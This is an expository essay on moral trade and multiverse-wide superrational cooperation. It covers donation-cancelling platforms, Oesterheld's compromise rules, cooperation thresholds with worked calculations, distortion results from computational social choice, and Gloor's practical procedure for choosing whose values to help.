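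Oesterheld quotes Ord, who considers it inefficient to have charities on both sides of the gun control and abortion debates. In *Moral Trade*, Ord imagines two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one that supports it. An onlooker suggests that they give the money to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both like. Each would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than $1,000 go to each side, so they agree.

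The sums don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could cancel $1,000 from each side and he could give the other $9,000 to gun control. If his charity were twice as effective as hers, $500 of his money would cancel $1,000 of hers. They don't have to agree about which charity is more effective. Suppose each thinks the other side's campaigners are only half as effective as their own. Each then believes that if both donate $1,000, the net effect will be the same as giving $500 to their own side. If they cancel, $2,000 goes to Oxfam instead, so each should accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

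Opposed campaigns may also have effects that both sides care about, such as a better-informed public or a more partisan political culture. Ord expects that even if these effects are good on balance, they will usually be worth only a small fraction of the donation.

Rebecca and Christopher make a deal, but Oesterheld's rule is for agents who stand down without one. This makes a large difference on Earth, because if Rebecca gives her money to Oxfam and Christopher doesn't, she has let the other side get ahead. To use the rule safely, she needs to know that the two sides are about equally strong among the people who follow it. An issue may divide the general public evenly while nearly all the rule's followers are on one side. If they withdraw, they leave the issue to opponents who have never heard of the rule.

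Ord argues that even an explicit deal requires two kinds of trust. *Factual trust* is confidence that the other person has done what she promised, and a receipt from the charity can provide it. *Counterfactual trust* is confidence that she would have acted differently without the deal. Christopher gains nothing if the deal cancels a donation that Rebecca was never going to make. A contract can't provide this second kind of trust, and Rebecca herself may not know for certain what she would have done.

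This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to cancel donations between strangers. Neyman's *Getting money out of politics and into charity* describes a platform that would do so for American election campaigns. If one candidate's supporters gave it $10 million and the other's gave $8 million, the platform would send $16 million to charity and the remaining $2 million to the first candidate. The difference between the campaigns' funds would not change. If a donor's $100 is matched, the opposing campaign gets $100 less and charity gets $200. Otherwise, her $100 goes to her own candidate as usual.

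But a donor who only cares about charity could pretend to support a candidate. Her $100 would go to charity, along with $100 from a real supporter of the other candidate. Neyman suggests sending only half of the matched money to charity. Her $100 would then produce at most $100 for charity, which she could achieve by donating it directly. One commenter objects that this makes the platform half as efficient. Neyman admits that he has no solution for a donor who cares a little about politics and more about charity.

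DuelGood, a nonprofit that redirects opposed political donations to a fund for highly effective charities, drew much the same criticism when its founders published *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations*. A commenter named Jason pointed out that cheats have a stronger incentive to take part than honest donors because they give up nothing. As a partial remedy, he proposed collecting the money in advance and sending it to the named campaign if nobody matches it, so that cheats would risk funding a campaign by accident. But he also found a way around this. Someone who already plans to give $500 to a campaign and $500 to charity can put $500 into the platform, see where it goes, and then give the other $500 to whichever of the two missed out. She still makes both donations as planned, and she may also have diverted $500 from her opponents.

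The more people cancel their donations, the more an individual can also gain by defecting, according to a comment on *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*. (The Double Impact Project is a similar platform for Republican and Democratic donors.) If donors on each side cancel $1 billion and one person gives $1 million directly to her party, hers is the only money spent on advertising. This temptation puts the donors back in a prisoner's dilemma.

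There are legal difficulties too. Repledge, a website that planned to cancel donations in the 2012 presidential election, never got beyond testing. Ord reports that one of the founders asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, but the commission split 3–3 and could not give a clear answer. Neyman, who spoke to the founders, refers instead to a ruling that the site was legal, but says that people could interpret the ruling in various ways and that the founders feared lawsuits from the parties. Ord knows of no such obstacle for donations that aren't election contributions, such as those to gun control charities. He suggests donors could state an exchange rate, for example by offering to cancel each of their dollars against 80 cents from the other side.

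None of the four projects in the table is the reverse of another, so the cancelling rule doesn't help the agent choose between them. It would apply if C's supporters were about to spend as much on stopping A's favourite project as she was on carrying it out.

### Benefiting many value systems at once

Once their opposed efforts have cancelled out, the agents need another use for their resources. In Ord's example, the two donors chose Oxfam because both supported it. Oesterheld generalises this into a rule to benefit many value systems at once and give low priority to issues that are very specific to oneself or to anyone else.

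A project that benefits everybody has a positive weighted sum whatever the weights are, so an agent who follows the rule only has to know whom a project helps and whom it harms. In the table, only the shared project helps all three value systems, so the agent will choose it, which is the right choice with the original weights.

However, counting the beneficiaries doesn't measure how much they gain. A project worth 1 point to each of A, B and C would also benefit all three, but its weighted sum would be 1, which is lower than any other in the table. The rule also works badly for supporters of a value system that has little in common with the rest, because they will contribute to one broadly supported project after another and get very little back.

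Gloor makes a related point about the phrase "positive for the compromise". Even if everyone always does things that are positive, some value systems can predictably lose out if people often fail to do what is best. He therefore distrusts general statements such as "reducing global warming is good from a cooperative perspective". Someone who hears this may do more work on global warming and never check whether she could do more good elsewhere. In the table, three of the four projects have no negative entries, and their weighted sums range from 2.7 to 5.5. (How far to concentrate on shared priorities, and how far on one's own comparative advantage, is a separate choice.)

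### Enlarging the pie

Oesterheld's next rule, a metaphor, is to try to increase the size of the compromise pie instead of the size of one's own piece. Like the sum, it counts a gain to someone else as well as a gain to oneself. It is more demanding than the earlier rules because it contains no exception for large sacrifices. An agent following it should give up everything she wanted from a decision if that makes the pie bigger.

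Tomasik explains when this would be good advice even for a selfish agent. Suppose she can give someone a benefit of 12 by giving up 5 herself. If bargains were fully enforceable and people could transfer utility to each other like money, the other person could give her back the 5 and they could share the remaining 7. She would gain from every trade in which the benefit was larger than the loss, so she should maximise total utility.

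In practice, the repayment may come late, in part or not at all. Tomasik adds that others don't always recognise a favour. If they assume the agent helps them because she believes in their cause, they may see no reason to repay her. He concludes that maximising the pie is often not in an agent's interest. Superrational cooperation doesn't depend on repayment, and Oesterheld shows that only the total matters if the agents' choices correlate perfectly and their situations are symmetrical. He calls these assumptions unrealistic.

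Another weakness is that "make the pie bigger" needs weights, though it sounds as if it doesn't. The agent cannot tell which pie is bigger without deciding how much a point for C is worth compared with a point for A. If she adds up the gains in the table without weights, her favourite project is worth 6, the shared project 14, B's speciality 9 and the rare opening 21, so the rare opening produces the largest pie. With the original weights, the shared project does. The rule is more useful as a warning against her favourite project, which is not the best she can do by either measure.

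### Serving whoever has most at stake

Under Oesterheld's next rule, the agent works for whichever prominent value systems have the highest stakes in her decision. The rule is based on the fact that if one term of the sum varies far more than the others, it will usually determine which option has the largest total. The agent can then ignore the other value systems, but to identify the highest stakes, she needs to know the difference between the best and worst outcomes for each value system, again on a common scale.

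A can gain anything from 0 to 10, so it has 10 points at stake, and B has 9. C has the most at stake, 24 points, because its possible results run from −4 to 20. An agent who follows the rule will therefore choose the rare opening for C.

But these stakes are unweighted. Multiplied by the weights, they come to 5 for A, 2.7 for B and 4.8 for C. A now has slightly more at stake than C, so the agent should go back to her own favourite, which has only the third-highest weighted sum. If C's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.21, the answer switches back to the rare opening. The shared project never wins, even though it gives A 7 of its possible 10 points and B 6 of its possible 9.

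The rule is unstable here because it serves one value system completely and gives no credit for almost satisfying several. It works much better when one party has far more at stake than the others. If a decision could destroy everything C cares about but would only inconvenience A and B, small errors in the weights won't matter.

### Asking what others would decide

The last and strongest rule on Oesterheld's list is to ask, before any policy decision, whether superrational cooperators with other values would plausibly arrive at the same decision. He includes it to make sure the agent assigns weights impartially. The rule mirrors the requirement that all participants maximise the same weighted sum.

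This question ranks above rules that can require large sacrifices because an agent who asks it honestly can't put her own values first in any of her decisions, whereas an agent who only does small favours can still do so in most of hers.

A's favourite project fails the test because supporters of C would probably not agree to a project that sets them back 4 points. The test can also reveal a bias in the weights. Suppose the agent had given A a weight of 0.5 only because she holds A's values. A supporter of C who reasoned the same way might give C a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. With those weights, the rare opening would be worth 10.25 and the shared project 3.75, so this supporter would make a different decision. If the weights instead reflect how many supporters each value system has, both agents should accept them, and both would choose the shared project.

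The user has to answer on behalf of people with other values, so she needs a good idea of how they reason. She should imagine a supporter of C in her own position, with her resources and the same four projects to choose from, because agents in other positions may follow the same policy and rightly do something else. If she asked whether agents everywhere would take the same action, she would reject every rare opportunity, because most agents never get one.

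### When the rules conflict

An agent who tries to benefit many value systems at once will choose the shared project, and one who serves whoever has most at stake (before weighting) will choose the rare opening. Both have applied their rules correctly, but which choice is better depends on C's weight. The shared project is better by 1 point if the weight is 0.2, and the rare opening is better by 2.8 points if it is 0.4. The agents are using rules because they don't know the weight, so they can't tell which choice is better.

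Oesterheld ranks the rules by how strong their implications are but doesn't say which should take precedence. An agent who can choose a rule after seeing her options therefore has a lot of freedom. She could defend the shared project because it helps everyone, the rare opening because C has the most at stake, or her own favourite because giving up 3 points is more than a small sacrifice. The rules can constrain her only if she has chosen an order or a tie-breaker beforehand.

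An agent could use the rules to narrow down the options and use rough weights only for the final choice. Here the rules leave the shared project and the rare opening as the two serious candidates. To decide between them, the agent only has to judge whether C's weight is above or below about 0.25, given the weights of A and B. If she can't tell, the two projects are probably close enough that choosing the wrong one will make the compromise only slightly worse.

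Another option is to make one rule the default and allow a limited exception. Gloor thinks it plausible that people should often work on what most value systems favour while looking out for special opportunities to help the less common ones. In the table, this means choosing the shared project unless a rare opportunity to help C appears. This approach fits his general principle that a rule should give everyone equal gains when everyone follows it diligently. But the exception has to stay rare. If the agent took an opportunity to help C in five of her ten decisions instead of one, A would gain 40 points, B would gain 30 and C would gain 105. C would then no longer be hard to benefit and would have no claim to special treatment.

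Agents who can't communicate must also find a way to all choose the same order. Oesterheld discusses a similar problem in a variation on the trillionaire's puzzle, in which exactly five of twenty people must reply to win a prize and their letters are numbered 1 to 20 on the back. If everyone decides before looking that only numbers 1 to 5 will reply, they are certain to win. Nobody has told them to use those numbers, but 1 to 5 is a more obvious choice than 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12. Economists call such an obvious choice a *Schelling point*, after Thomas Schelling. Oesterheld doesn't apply the idea to his own list, but it suggests that agents are more likely to all choose a simple order, such as one default with one exception, than an elaborate one.

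Gloor avoids most of this difficulty by using Oesterheld's rules only as a final "sanity check", in case his own procedure for choosing what to work on has led to something crazy. For this purpose, the rules don't have to agree on the best project. For example, an agent who had settled on B's speciality would find that it sacrifices everything she could have gained, helps only one value system, produces neither the largest pie nor the best result for whoever has most at stake, and has the lowest weighted sum with either set of weights.

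## Deciding how much cost to bear for others

Under the mildest of these rules, an agent helps others when she gives up little by doing so, but the rule leaves "little" undefined. She can make it precise by setting a *threshold*, the ratio of others' gain to her own loss above which she helps. An agent with a threshold of 5 will give up 3 points only if others gain more than 15. If utilities are on a common scale and weighted equally, maximising the compromise utility function amounts to a threshold of 1. An agent who never helps has an infinite threshold. A threshold near 1 creates larger gains from trade than a high one, but it also exposes the agent to larger losses if the others don't do their part.

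### Thresholds for agents whose choices correlate

Oesterheld works out the threshold for an idealised case. Suppose n agents face the same choice and their choices correlate perfectly, so either all of them help or none does. Each can produce c for her own values, or pick k agents at random and produce b for each of them. Their aims neither overlap nor clash, and their utilities are comparable. If nobody helps, each agent gets c. If everybody helps, the n agents hand out nk benefits between them, so each can expect k benefits of size b. She should therefore help if

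kb > c

An agent should help one other person (k = 1) whenever that person gains more than she loses. If she can give ten others 1 point each (k = 10), she should give up as much as 9 points to do so. The total number of agents doesn't affect the decision.

A short calculation extends Oesterheld's argument to two agents whose choices correlate less than perfectly. Write C for helping and D for refusing, as in the donation game. P(C|C) is the probability that the other agent helps if she does, and P(C|D) is the probability that he helps if she doesn't. She can expect P(C|C)b − c from helping and P(C|D)b from refusing, so she should help if

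b/c > 1 / (P(C|C) − P(C|D))

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold is 1/0.6, or 5/3. She should give up 3 points only if the other agent gains more than 5. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.39 give the same result, because the threshold depends only on the difference between them. An agent who is sure that the other will help her regardless of what she does has no superrational reason to help him.

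At the altruism fair, the ratio for an hour of organising is 1.25 (12.5 points for 10), so the difference between the probabilities must be more than 0.8. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 differ by only 0.6, so each club should stay at its booth. In the donation game, the ratio is 7.6 ($38 for $5), so a difference of about 0.13 is enough.

An agent may also doubt that superrationality works at all. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that her choice is any evidence about the other agent's, the expected difference falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the threshold doubles to 10/3. Gloor similarly says that people need to be especially confident in multiverse-wide cooperation before they take on work that greatly sets back their own aims.

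An agent's correlation with any one stranger in a distant region is presumably tiny. If her helping makes him only 1% more likely to help, the formula gives a threshold of 100. Oesterheld replies that the number of agents makes up for this. Suppose 99.99% of agents don't correlate with her at all, but the remaining billion each become 1% more likely to cooperate if she does. She can then expect 10 million more cooperators.

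Whether that lowers her threshold depends on who benefits. If each of the 10 million helped one individual chosen at random from all ten trillion agents, she would have a one-in-a-million chance of being helped, so her threshold would be a million.

Multiverse-wide cooperation avoids this problem because its participants care about how the world turns out, so a favour to a value system benefits all its supporters at once. Suppose n correlated agents (including her) share her values and another n have different values, with a 1% correlation throughout. If she helps the others' values, she should expect 0.01(n − 1) more agents on her own side to do the same, each at a cost of c to her values. She should also expect 0.01n more agents on the other side to help her values by b each. Her threshold is then

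(1 + 0.01(n − 1)) / 0.01n

This equals 100 if n is 1, about 2 if n is 100, and about 1.01 if n is 10,000. In a large enough world, her own sacrifice is trivial compared with what the correlated agents do, and free riders don't affect either side of the comparison. So Oesterheld seems right that many weak correlations have much the same implications as a few strong ones.

However, the calculation assumes that she correlates equally with both sides. If the correlation is 5% with agents who share her values and 1% with the rest, the threshold approaches 5 as n grows. If she correlates only with near-copies of herself, who share her values, she has no reason to help anyone else. Oesterheld is sceptical that correlations are so narrow, since agents with all kinds of values can use the same decision theory. He admits that firm conclusions are difficult to draw without an agreed formal theory of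 how such agents reason.

Oesterheld also considers negative correlations, where some agents are less likely to help if a given agent does. He finds this implausible, because someone who learned that one randomly chosen agent cooperates would normally raise her estimate of how many others do. Negative correlations are also mathematically limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree, so a large group cannot consist entirely of opposites. Oesterheld measures correlation by covariance, which for two yes-or-no choices lies between −1/4 and 1/4. An average agent's covariances with all the others can add up to as much as (n − 1)/4 but never to less than −1/4. In a group of 1,001, the sum can range from −0.25 to 250. He suggests that agents should plan as if positive correlations dominate, because their choices would hardly matter otherwise, though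 he isn't sure this argument works.

### Thresholds for agents who expect repayment

Tomasik asks the same question about people who do interact: at what cost to yourself should you stop helping others? The threshold would be 1 if recipients reliably repaid every favour, but cheating, accidents and unrecognised favours make repayment unreliable.

These problems raise the threshold in the same way as a weak correlation. If an agent expects to get back a fraction f of the benefit she provides, she should help when b/c is more than 1/f. For example, if she would give up 5 to provide a benefit of 12, she should help if she expects to get back at least 42% of it.

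Tomasik adds that cooperation has overhead. The parties have to negotiate and check that each has kept its word. Suppose this takes 2 points from the agent. She now needs to recover 7 of the 12 points, or 58%. If the favour were ten times as large and the overhead stayed the same, she would need only 43%. If the favour were a tenth as large, she would give up 0.5 points plus 2 points of overhead to provide 1.2, and even recovering all 1.2 would leave her worse off. So a threshold based on the ratio alone will be too generous for small favours between parties who have to check up on each other.

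In business, a firm can often check whether its partner is cooperating, because it can see what the partner has done for it, and the partner is unlikely to have done it without expecting something back. With many players, it is harder to turn defection into cooperation, and one agent's efforts may have no effect on the rest. Tomasik doesn't propose a number for how much an agent should give up for others. He thinks the right amount depends on the expectations, norms and enforcement in each situation, and he doubts that game theory can settle it, because social life isn't a series of two-player repeated prisoner's dilemmas. He suggests looking at how much people give up in real cases.

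### How much of the gain a threshold keeps

An agent with a threshold above 1 will turn down some chances to raise the total. How much this matters depends on which chances come up. In a model invented for illustration, two agents get equally frequent chances to help each other. Helping gives the other agent a benefit b at a cost c to the helper. The benefits and costs vary independently, and both follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small values are common and large ones rare (about 37% exceed 1 and 5% exceed 3). Both agents have the same threshold r, and help whenever b is more than r times c.

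For a given c, the probability that b exceeds rc is e^(−rc). When it does, b is on average 1 higher than rc, because an exponential distribution looks the same from any starting point. Averaging over all possible costs gives a benefit per chance of

∫ (rc + 1) e^(−rc) e^(−c) dc = (2r + 1)/(1 + r)²

and a cost per chance of

∫ c e^(−rc) e^(−c) dc = 1/(1 + r)²

where both integrals run from 0 to infinity. The joint gain is the difference, 2r/(1 + r)². It reaches its maximum of 1/2 when r is 1, so a threshold of r keeps a share of 4r/(1 + r)² of the possible gain.

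| Threshold | How often the agent helps | Cost to the helper per chance | Joint gain per chance | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100% |
| **5/3** | 38% | 0.14 | 0.47 | 94% |
| **2** | 33% | 0.11 | 0.44 | 89% |
| **3** | 25% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 75% |
| **10** | 9% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 33% |

A threshold of 5/3 loses only 6% of the possible gain because the agents turn down only chances to help where the benefit is at most two thirds larger than the cost, and these add little. A slight bias towards oneself loses little for the same reason. In Oesterheld's argument for impartial weights, an agent who counted her own utility 1.2 times as heavily as the other's missed a profitable trade. In this model, her bias amounts to a threshold of 1.2, which loses less than 1% of the possible gain. The loss would be much larger if most chances had benefits only slightly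 above their costs.

A helper gives up much less with a higher threshold. At a threshold of 3, she gives up a quarter as much as at a threshold of 1, and the pair still keep three quarters of the gain. At a threshold of r, the other agent gains 2r + 1 points for every point she gives up, which is 3 points at a threshold of 1, 7 at a threshold of 3 and 21 at a threshold of 10. If her only alternative is never to help, a threshold of 1 is better when following it makes the other agent at least 33 percentage points more likely to follow it too. The required increase is only 14 percentage points for a threshold of 3 and about 5 for a threshold of 10.

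Being too generous is just as wasteful in this model. Agents who help whenever the benefit is more than a third of the cost also keep 75% of the gain. Agents who always help gain nothing, because the average benefit equals the average cost.

### When weighing each case isn't worth it

So far the agents have known every benefit and cost without effort. Gloor describes using a simple rule as accepting a loss of accuracy for the sake of practicality. In the model, exact weighing produces a joint gain of 0.5 per chance and a threshold of 3 produces 0.375, so the loss is 0.125 per chance, or an eighth of the average benefit. The threshold is therefore better if it saves more than that in time and effort.

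It will save that much only if the agent can recognise a good case at a glance. Working out whether the ratio of benefit to cost is above 3 is no easier than working out whether it is above 1. But she might see at a glance that one case is clearly worthwhile and another clearly isn't. In the model, the benefit is more than three times the cost in a quarter of cases and less than a third of the cost in another quarter. If she can settle these at once, she has to weigh only the remaining half. Weighing them raises the average joint gain from 0.375 to 0.5, or by 0.25 for each case she weighs. So she should weigh the doubtful cases if the effort is less than 0.25 per case, and otherwise turn them down.

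She could also consider only her own cost, which she probably knows best. If she helps whenever it costs her less than 1, the average benefit, the joint gain is 1/e, or about 0.37 per chance to help. This is 74% of the maximum, almost the same as with a threshold of 3. She will sometimes give up 0.9 to provide 0.1, but she only needs to know what her favours are worth to others on average, not what each one is worth.

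Estimates of other people's benefits will often be wrong, and a consistent bias in effect multiplies the threshold. If an agent thinks everyone else gains half as much as they really do, her threshold of 1 works like 2 and keeps 89% of the gain, while a threshold of 3 works like 6 and keeps 49%. If she overestimates their benefits tenfold, a threshold of 1 works like 0.1 and keeps 33%, while 3 works like 0.3 and keeps 71%. A high threshold therefore protects people who tend to overestimate how much they help others, but is bad for people who tend to underestimate it.

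Errors can also go in both directions. Suppose her estimate of the ratio is three times too high half the time and three times too low the other half, whatever the true benefit and cost. A threshold of 1 then keeps 75% of the gain and a threshold of 3 keeps 68%, so there is nothing to be said for caution. If the estimates are off by a factor of ten, a threshold of 1 keeps 33% and a threshold of 10 keeps 52%. Caution starts to pay when the errors exceed a factor of about four. (A threshold of 0.1 would also keep 52%, but an agent who used it would lose far more if the others didn't help.)

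The results change most if a few chances are worth far more than the rest. Suppose one chance in a hundred offers a benefit of 100, while the others are as before. A threshold of 3 now keeps 92% of the possible gain instead of 75%, and a threshold of 10 keeps 78% instead of 33%, because even a very cautious agent will take the best chances. But these rare chances account for two thirds of the possible gain. An agent who weighs all the ordinary cases perfectly and fails to notice the rare ones keeps only a third. She would do better to adopt a high threshold and spend the time she saves looking for exceptional chances. (Whose values lose most when agents miss such chances is a separate problem.)

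### What coarse information costs a group

All these percentages depend on an invented mix of benefits and costs. Researchers in computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science, have studied a similar problem without assuming any particular mix. They ask how much total utility a group can lose when it chooses an option with limited information about what its members want, such as each member's ranking of the options.

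Their measure is *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best option's total utility to that of the option the group chooses. A distortion of 1 means no loss. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) credits the idea to a 2006 paper by Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein and illustrates it with two options, a and b. Half the voters prefer a and half prefer b, so the rankings favor neither. Suppose the group chooses a. Those who preferred it may have been almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while the rest valued b at 1 and a at 0. For every 100 voters, a then has a total utility of about 25 and b about 75, so b is about three times as good as the option the group chose.

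A threshold also has a distortion. An agent with a threshold of 3 turns down a chance to help only if the benefit is at most three times the cost, so helping could be worth up to three times what she keeps. In the exponential model, the agents get an average total of 1.375 per chance out of a possible 1.5, so perfect choices would give them only 9% more. This percentage is much smaller than the 25% of the gain they lose because distortion includes what the agents would have had without cooperating.

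The results for voting depend heavily on the assumption that each voter's utilities for all the options add up to 1, which is another way of putting utility functions on a common scale. Without it, a single voter could have an enormous utility for one option, and no method could detect this from rankings. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) shows that even a method that chooses partly at random could then have a distortion that grows in proportion to m, the number of options. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) also concludes that rankings reveal little about total utility without a restriction of this kind.

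Even with the assumption, rankings can be a poor guide. Under plurality voting, the option with the most first places wins. With n voters and m options, the winner must come first for at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them must value it at 1/m or more, so its total value is at least n/m². No option can have a total value above n, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 for ten options. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, no method that uses only rankings and makes no random choices can improve on this rate of growth. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, has no upper limit on its distortion.

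Choosing partly at random reduces the worst-case loss. Boutilier and colleagues propose tossing a coin. On heads, the group picks an option at random, with every option equally likely. On tails, each option's chance of being picked is proportional to its score, which is 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place, and so on. For ten options, this guarantees a distortion of less than 12. The random choice gives a chance to options that look unpopular in the rankings but may matter a great deal to someone. Boutilier and colleagues also prove that no method based on rankings can keep the distortion below roughly the square root of the number of options in every case.

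Knowing how the voters' preferences relate to one another helps even more. In one common model, voters and candidates are points in a space of opinions, and a voter's loss from a candidate is the distance between them. Anshelevich and colleagues report that the best method that doesn't use chance has a distortion of 3 in this model, however many candidates there are, even though it uses only the voters' rankings. Picking one voter at random and electing that voter's favourite does slightly better than 3 on average.

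Groups can also ask voters for something other than a ranking. *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) treats the question as part of the voting method and measures the length of each answer in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (Mandal, Shah and Woodruff) later showed almost exactly how much information a group needs. To keep distortion down to d, each voter must supply about m/d bits if the question is fixed in advance, or about m/d³ if it is drawn at random. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors and assume that all voters answer the same question. Halving the distortion requires about twice as much information from each voter with a fixed question and about eight times as much with a random one.

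Distortion also depends on what the bits describe. A full ranking of m options takes about m log m bits and leaves a distortion of about √m at best. If voters instead report approximate utilities for their favourite options, they need only about m log log m bits, and the distortion stays below a fixed limit however many options there are. An agent with little time should therefore find out roughly how much a few projects matter to each value system before she tries to rank them all. Adding even one numerical utility to each voter's ranking can also help. In a method described by Anshelevich and colleagues, this reduces the distortion from the order of m² to the order of m.

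In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues compare ways for residents to say how a city should spend public money. They find that asking people which projects they value above a stated level works better than asking them to rank the projects or draw up their own budget. This format is one of the most practical, and it resembles a cooperation threshold.

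A group can leave only so many people out of a decision. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves that, in the model with positions and distances, a method without random choices needs at least 2n/(α + 1) bits in total from n voters to keep the distortion to at most α, where α is 3 or more. For a distortion of 3, that is half a bit per voter. The proof needs only two serious candidates. If the method collects information from too few voters, the rest may all be at the losing candidate's position. A compromise based only on the most familiar value systems carries the same kind of risk.

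These are worst cases, and *Beyond the worst case* (2023) points out that a method's distortion depends only on the worst set of votes, however rarely it would occur. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) studies the expected loss instead and proposes a method with good guarantees whatever the distribution of utilities. Typical losses may be very small. Boutilier and colleagues took the ratings that about 50,000 people had given to the same eight jokes, divided most of these people into 406 groups of 100, and chose a joke for each group using only its members' rankings. With the Borda count, which in theory has no upper limit on its distortion, the best joke was on average less than 1% better than the chosen one, and at worst about 10% better.

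Boutilier and colleagues call these results limited and only suggestive. Jokes are also an easy test, because few people care so much about one joke that their preference should outweigh everyone else's. The stakes can vary much more between value systems. In the theory, large losses arise when many voters are nearly indifferent and a minority cares intensely, which a ranking cannot show. An agent might notice such a minority by comparing benefits with costs, even crudely, but not by only counting how many value systems favour each project.

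## Choosing whose values to help and what work to do

An agent can use a threshold to decide how much to give up for others, but she also has to choose whom to help and what to work on. Gloor offers a ten-step procedure for this, called "How to trade, practically", in place of his ideal one. He deliberately errs on the side of making it too simple, reasoning that if even a crude version looks promising, it becomes more believable that people could cooperate well enough to give others a reason to join.

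### A practical procedure

The agent starts with the value systems she can observe on Earth, so she doesn't have to speculate about aliens. She gives each one a preliminary weight based on how many of its supporters take multiverse-wide cooperation seriously and how influential they are. In his shorter introduction, Gloor compares worlds to television channels. A channel picked at random will probably resemble some of the others, and likewise some distant civilisations probably contain people with values like those on Earth. The agent still has to decide who counts as taking cooperation seriously. Few people do, so reclassifying a handful could change the weights considerably.

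Gloor's second step is to flatten the distribution of values towards what one would expect without accidents of history. A movement's first members influence who joins later, so a value system may be common among the interested people only because one of its supporters heard of the idea early. To correct for this, he suggests using surveys of people's moral intuitions, perhaps including people who reject superrationality. Suppose 80% of the interested people mainly want to reduce suffering, but only 30% of people in a broad survey lean that way. People who accept unusual arguments about decisions may also tend to hold certain values for reasons unrelated to history, so the right weight is probably somewhere between the two figures, though the procedure doesn't determine where.

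Third, she finds out which projects would benefit each value system most. She can ask its supporters, or check and correct their reasoning if she thinks she is better at working out what their values imply. Correcting their reasoning is risky because she may replace their aims with her own while thinking she is fixing their mistakes.

She can't study every unfamiliar value system, so in the fourth step she chooses at random. The probability of studying one should reflect how common it is and whether the time would be well spent. If a value system has 2% of the weight, each agent might study it with a probability of 2%. Out of a hundred agents, about two will study it and the rest can do other work. Those two will probably have a comparative advantage in helping its supporters, because hardly anyone else knows what they want. However, there is a 13% chance that none of the hundred will study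 it. The method also fails if people ignore random results they don't like.

The fifth step is to improve the projects on the list. The agent gives low priority to projects that would set supporters of different value systems against each other. If a small sacrifice would make a project less harmful or more widely useful, she makes it. In the earlier example with value systems A, B and C, A's favourite project gave A 10 points and took 4 from C, for a weighted sum of 4.2. If a change reduced A's gain by 1 point and removed the harm to C, the sum would rise to 4.5. If it also gave B 2 points, the sum would be 5.1. In a stronger version of this step, she merges several projects into one.

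She also looks for projects that are good for nearly everyone but are not on any group's list, because in the third step she looked only for each group's best projects. Gloor also allows for very general projects, such as encouraging people who are undecided about ethics to follow multiverse-wide cooperation instead of spending time on ethical deliberation. This example is questionable, because Oesterheld thinks many agents elsewhere probably want people to reflect more on their values.

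Some value systems will lose more than others from these changes. In the sixth step, the agent roughly estimates which ones lose disproportionately and gives them extra weight. She also gives extra weight to projects that benefit many value systems. Gloor accepts intuition or a quick calculation here. This risks compensating a group for giving up plans it should never have had.

Seventh, she compares herself with other people who are interested in cooperating and asks which of the projects she is especially well placed to do. If one clearly stands out, she concentrates on it. If several are plausible, she chooses among them at random, using the weights from the earlier steps as probabilities. This prevents everyone with the same doubts from choosing the same popular cause. Gloor thinks it is hopeless to estimate one's comparative advantage over agents in unknown parts of the multiverse, but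 fairly manageable to compare oneself with people on Earth. He leaves open how large an apparent advantage has to be before one acts on it, and whether to be cautious or to experiment.

The eighth step is to do small favours for others, which she can still do while concentrating on one project. She might draw a value system at random each month, think for an hour about how to help it, and carry out any idea that seems promising and doesn't take too much time or money. She will probably find the easiest favours in the first hour, so that hour will usually achieve much more than a later one.

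Ninth, she coordinates with other cooperators if she can. They can rank one another's strengths and agree on who does what, which makes it much easier to see who has a comparative advantage. They also no longer have to rely on chance to cover the rare value systems, since a group of a hundred can assign two people to the value system with 2% of the weight. Tenth, she does the sanity check against Oesterheld's rules.

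Gloor admits that many of these steps rely on intuition, and that it isn't obvious the procedure would still produce gains once people make the likely mistakes. He hopes that people who sincerely try to be impartial will be as likely to give a value system too much weight as too little. This seems optimistic for the steps that depend on knowing what others want, because most people understand their own values best and can more easily think of projects that serve them.

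### Why including more value systems isn't always better

Gloor argues that including more value systems doesn't by itself get an agent more help for her own, even though it gives more agents a reason to help. New participants give her values only a proportionate share of their attention, and this share shrinks as more value systems join. Suppose *n* equally large groups each divide their effort equally among all *n* value systems. Each value system then receives 1/*n* of the effort of *n* groups, or one group's worth, which is what it had before. The gains from cooperation come from shared priorities and from giving work to the agents who do it best.

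A larger number of value systems does give an agent more chances to find one that she is well placed to help, but she also needs time to learn about them. An invented model shows how these effects balance. Suppose her usefulness to each value system is a random number between 0 and 1, and she works for the one she can help most. With *n* value systems, her usefulness to that one is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. If learning about each value system takes 1% of her time, what she achieves is

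(1 − *n*/100) × *n*/(*n* + 1)

This is 0.50 with one value system, 0.73 with three and 0.82 with nine, the best number of systems. With fifty it falls to 0.49, slightly less than with one. If learning took a tenth as long, the best number would be about thirty.

Gloor uses the shrinking share to reject a wager on multiverse-wide cooperation. The wager says that an agent should act as if such cooperation works, even if she doubts it, because her decisions would then have consequences in vastly more places. Gloor objects that she would also have to serve many more value systems, which cancels out the wider scope. In a comment that Gloor prints as an endnote, Oesterheld adds that a different wager succeeds. Suppose that on one theory an agent's choices correlate with those of ten agents who share her values and none who don't, while on another they correlate with those of a million who share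 her values and 200,000 who don't. She has far more at stake if the second theory is true, and on that theory she can also cooperate with agents who have other values.

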